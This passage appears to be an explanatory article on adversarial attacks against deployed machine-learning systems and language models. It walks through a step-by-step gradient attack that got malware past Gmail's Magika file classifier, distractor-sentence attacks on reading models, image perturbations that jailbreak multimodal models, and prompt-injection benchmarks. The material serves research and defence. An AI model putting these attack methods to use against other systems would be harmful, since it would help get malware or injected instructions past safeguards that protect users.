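They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a deep-learning system it used to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined some of the others and found decades-old tricks.

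This evidence fits the view that gradient attacks are rare, but it could miss some of them. The researchers looked only at pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker followed the gradient well past the decision boundary, the detector would accept the page with high confidence, and the sample would exclude it. An incident database also contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. When discussing whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers wrote in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

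There are good economic reasons to expect gradient attacks to be rare. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team submitted last and the third-placed team first, so query counts don't measure the time people spent. Only three of the 88 security papers gave the cost of an attack or defence in money.

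Deployed systems also give attackers less information than most experiments assume. Facebook's spam filter had several layers, and the first ones were meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision came after a delay, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from each attempt. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that watch computer networks for intruders. Outsiders cannot see these models' gradients, and the models' input features are linked in ways that limit what an attacker can change.

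### Getting malware through Gmail

Researchers have nevertheless fooled some commercial antivirus products. Biggio's 2025 lecture describes an attack that got past them by copying sections of harmless programs into malware. It chooses the best sections by trial and error and needs no gradients.

The clearest case of a gradient attack on a deployed system is in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), in which Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google studied how Gmail checks attachments. Running the most advanced scanners on every file would be too slow, so Gmail first looks for signs of known malware. Then a neural network called Magika, alongside other tools, identifies the type of file and sends it to a suitable scanner. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

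The attack was therefore on Magika and not on the scanners, which are much harder to fool. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same parameters, so anyone could calculate its gradients. The attack works as follows:

1. Use the gradient to list promising replacements for each byte of the file that the attacker can safely change.
2. Try a batch of randomly chosen replacements from the list.
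3. Keep the one that brings Magika closest to the wrong answer, and repeat.

Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. Working with the Gmail team, the researchers also showed that some altered malware could get past the whole system. They had permission and sent the files only to themselves.

No criminal is known to have used this attack, and Nasr and colleagues agree that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm. They accept the common explanation that using gradients is rarely the easiest method. Gmail was an exception because the parameters were public and the usual alternative, hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner, takes a lot of work.

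Google has since replaced the model with one that is harder to attack, partly by keeping some details secret. Even a well-resourced attacker now has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. This doesn't guarantee security, because malware authors can often change thousands of bytes without affecting what a file does. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to make Magika hard enough to attack that it would no longer be the easiest way in.

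## What carried over to language models?

To fool Magika, an attacker had to replace whole bytes, because a byte can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Words have the same limitation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate the gradient, which describes how the model's loss changes with those numbers. But a small step along the gradient almost always ends at a list of numbers that matches no token. The attacker has to switch to a different token, and over that distance the gradient predicts the change in loss poorly. Testing every possibility is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different passages of ten tokens.

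Researchers also have no agreed measure of what counts as a small change to a text. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gives the example of a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880. Replacing the name and one digit makes it a sentence about somebody else in 1881. The edit is short, but it changes the fact stated, so an evaluator cannot assume the old answer is still correct, as they could with a slightly altered image.

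### Sentences that distract

Jia and Liang got around this by leaving the original passage alone and adding a sentence to the end. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. They built each extra sentence from the question:

1. Change what the question asks, by swapping words for their opposites and names or numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
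2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Ask people to correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

The attack tried up to five of these sentences on each question and kept the one that led to the worst answer. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but keeping the worst of several answers also counts careless mistakes. When one sentence was chosen at random instead, people scored 89.2 and the models averaged 46.6.

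Dropping the requirement for grammar made the attack stronger. Jia and Liang searched for ten-word strings that confused a particular model, using the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The average score of four models fell to 6.7. These strings transferred to other models much less well than the grammatical sentences did. Strings made for one model cut that model's score to 4.8 but left the other three between 46.4 and 60.5.

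When a grammatical sentence caused a mistake, the model took its answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time. These models failed to react to a change that altered the meaning, which is nearly the opposite of the usual mistake with images, where a network reacts to a change that means nothing. Jia and Liang call this failure "overstability", and Jacobsen and colleagues later found something similar in MNIST networks that had learned to ignore small changes.

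Training a model on such sentences helped against the original attack but did little against a modified version. One model's score under the original attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after this training. Jia and Liang then used different fake answers and put the extra sentence at the start of the paragraph. The model scored 39.2 on this version, compared with 34.3 without the training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

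### Pictures bring the gradient back

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. In a common design, an image network turns the picture into embeddings, which the language model processes together with the word embeddings. An attacker with access to the model can backpropagate from the words of its answer to the pixels and, as in earlier attacks, change the pixels by tiny amounts.

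In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared attacks through text with attacks through images. They first tried published text attacks on test cases they had already solved by brute force. The attacks missed most of the known solutions, so a model could withstand them without being robust. Altered images worked far better and could steer every image-accepting model they tested into writing text it would normally avoid. They tested only open models, which were smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the method did not depend on size.

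The image network in such a system is often CLIP or a similar model. The images that CLIP matches to a description vary in many directions, so it is unsurprising that an attacker can find a suitable one. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also work, since the altered images had shown that harmful embeddings exist.

### What counts as a wrong answer?

Carlini, Florian Tramèr and two others later argued in *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) that research on attacking and defending models has become harder since it moved to language models, because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They wrote in the subtitle that the field "is not making any progress". The table applies their argument to two tests, one of a CIFAR-10 classifier and one of a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests.

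| | CIFAR-10 classifier | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may submit | A test image with each value changed by up to 8/255 | Any text |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A harmful answer, in the opinion of a person or another model |
| How to search for the worst case | Follow the gradient of the loss | No formula for harm exists, and people often do better than programs |
| What a defence may cost | Clean accuracy | Usefulness on an open-ended range of tasks |
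| Whether others can repeat the test | Yes, with the same network | Often not, because companies update models without saying so |

Suppose that a chatbot answers 40 of 100 harmful requests, but 15 of the answers are too vague to help anyone. A judging program that counts every response except a refusal as a success reports a success rate of 40%, while one that also excludes the vague answers reports 25%. Two people who run the same attack on the same image classifier don't have this disagreement. A defender who filters the chatbot's answers with a program much like the judge can also get a nearly perfect score, even if both programs miss the same harmful answers.

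Attacks on chatbots don't have to limit how much the input changes, because the attacker's goal is different. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog doesn't fool an image classifier, since the correct label changes too. But a chatbot should never give certain answers, whatever the input, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Most certificates and adversarial training therefore lose the assumption they rely on, which is that there is a known region around each input to protect.

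Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their own argument. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked in 2018. Another is that a chatbot's task may be easier than a classifier's. A classifier has to recognise guacamole without ever calling a cat guacamole, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain content altogether. Rando and colleagues answer that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, so even defining what the chatbot must avoid is hard.

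They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack with typical attacks, but say that worst-case robustness has barely improved and that nobody can measure it well. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the science choose narrow problems with exact rules, as the field once did with small perturbations.

Rando and colleagues' argument is strongest for harmful requests. It is weaker for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. The attacker can still write anything, but it is often easy to check whether the attack succeeded, for example by seeing whether the model sent a message it was not supposed to send. They acknowledge this. The same difference between the two problems appears in experiments on whether models become more robust when they do more computation before answering.

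### More computation before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and developers can let it write more of them. Wojciech Zaremba, who had proposed the joint paper of 2013, tested this as a defence with colleagues at OpenAI in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025). They gave two reasoning models tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic problems containing text that the models were supposed to ignore. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning did not require engineers to know the attack in advance, and it improves ordinary performance instead of reducing it.

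More reasoning did not reliably help when the rule itself was ambiguous. An attacker can look for a wording that the policy does not clearly allow or forbid, and more reasoning does not resolve that ambiguity.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same division in twelve open models. They varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. Its success rate at keeping a secret phrase rose from around 60% to 80%. The models' handling of harmful requests hardly changed.

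These results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues instead checked the reasoning for injected instructions or secrets, longer reasoning did worse. Another model's score on prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something it should not, the chance that $L$ tokens reveal something is at least

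$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a model may mention an injected instruction only to reject it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't completely solve the problem, because some models can act through tools while they are still reasoning.

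#### Altered pictures need a robust image network

Extra reasoning helped much less with altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced the success rate of attacks on an OpenAI model only from 46% to 39%, in a test using 200 images with changes of up to 16/255 made to fool other models. The paper proposes that extra computation helps more when the altered input resembles the model's training data. A model can follow an instruction to ignore small changes only if it can still make out the picture.

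They tested this on three versions of the model LLaVA: one with ordinary training, one whose image network had some adversarial training, and one with a lot of it. The table gives each version's accuracy at choosing from 30 labels for the 200 pictures, with and without writing out its reasoning first.

| Adversarial training | Original pictures, direct answer | Original pictures, with reasoning | Altered pictures, direct answer | Altered pictures, with reasoning |
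|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Some | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| A great deal | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On altered pictures, reasoning added 6.5 points for the ordinary model and 9.5 and 11 for the other two. The test used only 200 pictures, so differences this small between the gains are weak evidence. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained only 0.5 and 5 points on a harder version of the test, so model size does not seem to be the deciding factor.

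A test with white-box attacks showed a clearer difference. McDonald and colleagues counted how many steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) were needed to make each model misdescribe an object, with changes of up to 64/255. They then added a correct description of the object to the prompt, told the model to trust the text over the picture, and repeated the description up to five times. For the most robust model, the average rose from 25 steps to 63. For the ordinary model, it rose only from 6 to 7. With changes of up to 16/255, the model with some adversarial training also improved, from 19 steps to 27. But the added text contained the right answer, so this experiment measures whether a model can use a hint while under attack more than whether longer reasoning protects it.

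Adversarial training, an old defence for image classifiers, still matters for models that can reason. The best evidence comes from McDonald and colleagues, who tested a reasoning model before and after adversarial training of its image network. Letting the model reason for thousands of tokens made it much more robust only after that training.

### Prompt injection in 2026

The clearest recent progress is on prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that people submitted to public competitions. An attack succeeds if the model takes a harmful action, such as sending out private data. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within a given number of attempts.

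| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Best model from another developer | – | 9.2% |
| Most other models | – | 24% to 53% |

Gray Swan ran the tests, but the comparison between companies is uneven. It tested Anthropic's models with some general safeguards on, and the other companies' public versions may or may not have had similar ones. The scores also depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark, less than half its rate on the later one. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports progress, describing that model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, although The Decoder notes that OpenAI had earlier said the problem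 might never be fully solved.

A low average success rate can still leave a serious risk, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attack on 1,000 agents would succeed against one on average. Anthropic also warns that a model may do well against a fixed set of known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones, so it runs adaptive tests, as researchers on image defences learned to do.

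The same document reports mixed results on harmful requests. Without extra safety instructions, the new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI Security Institute found after two years of testing that safeguards were improving but people could still bypass them in some way on every system.
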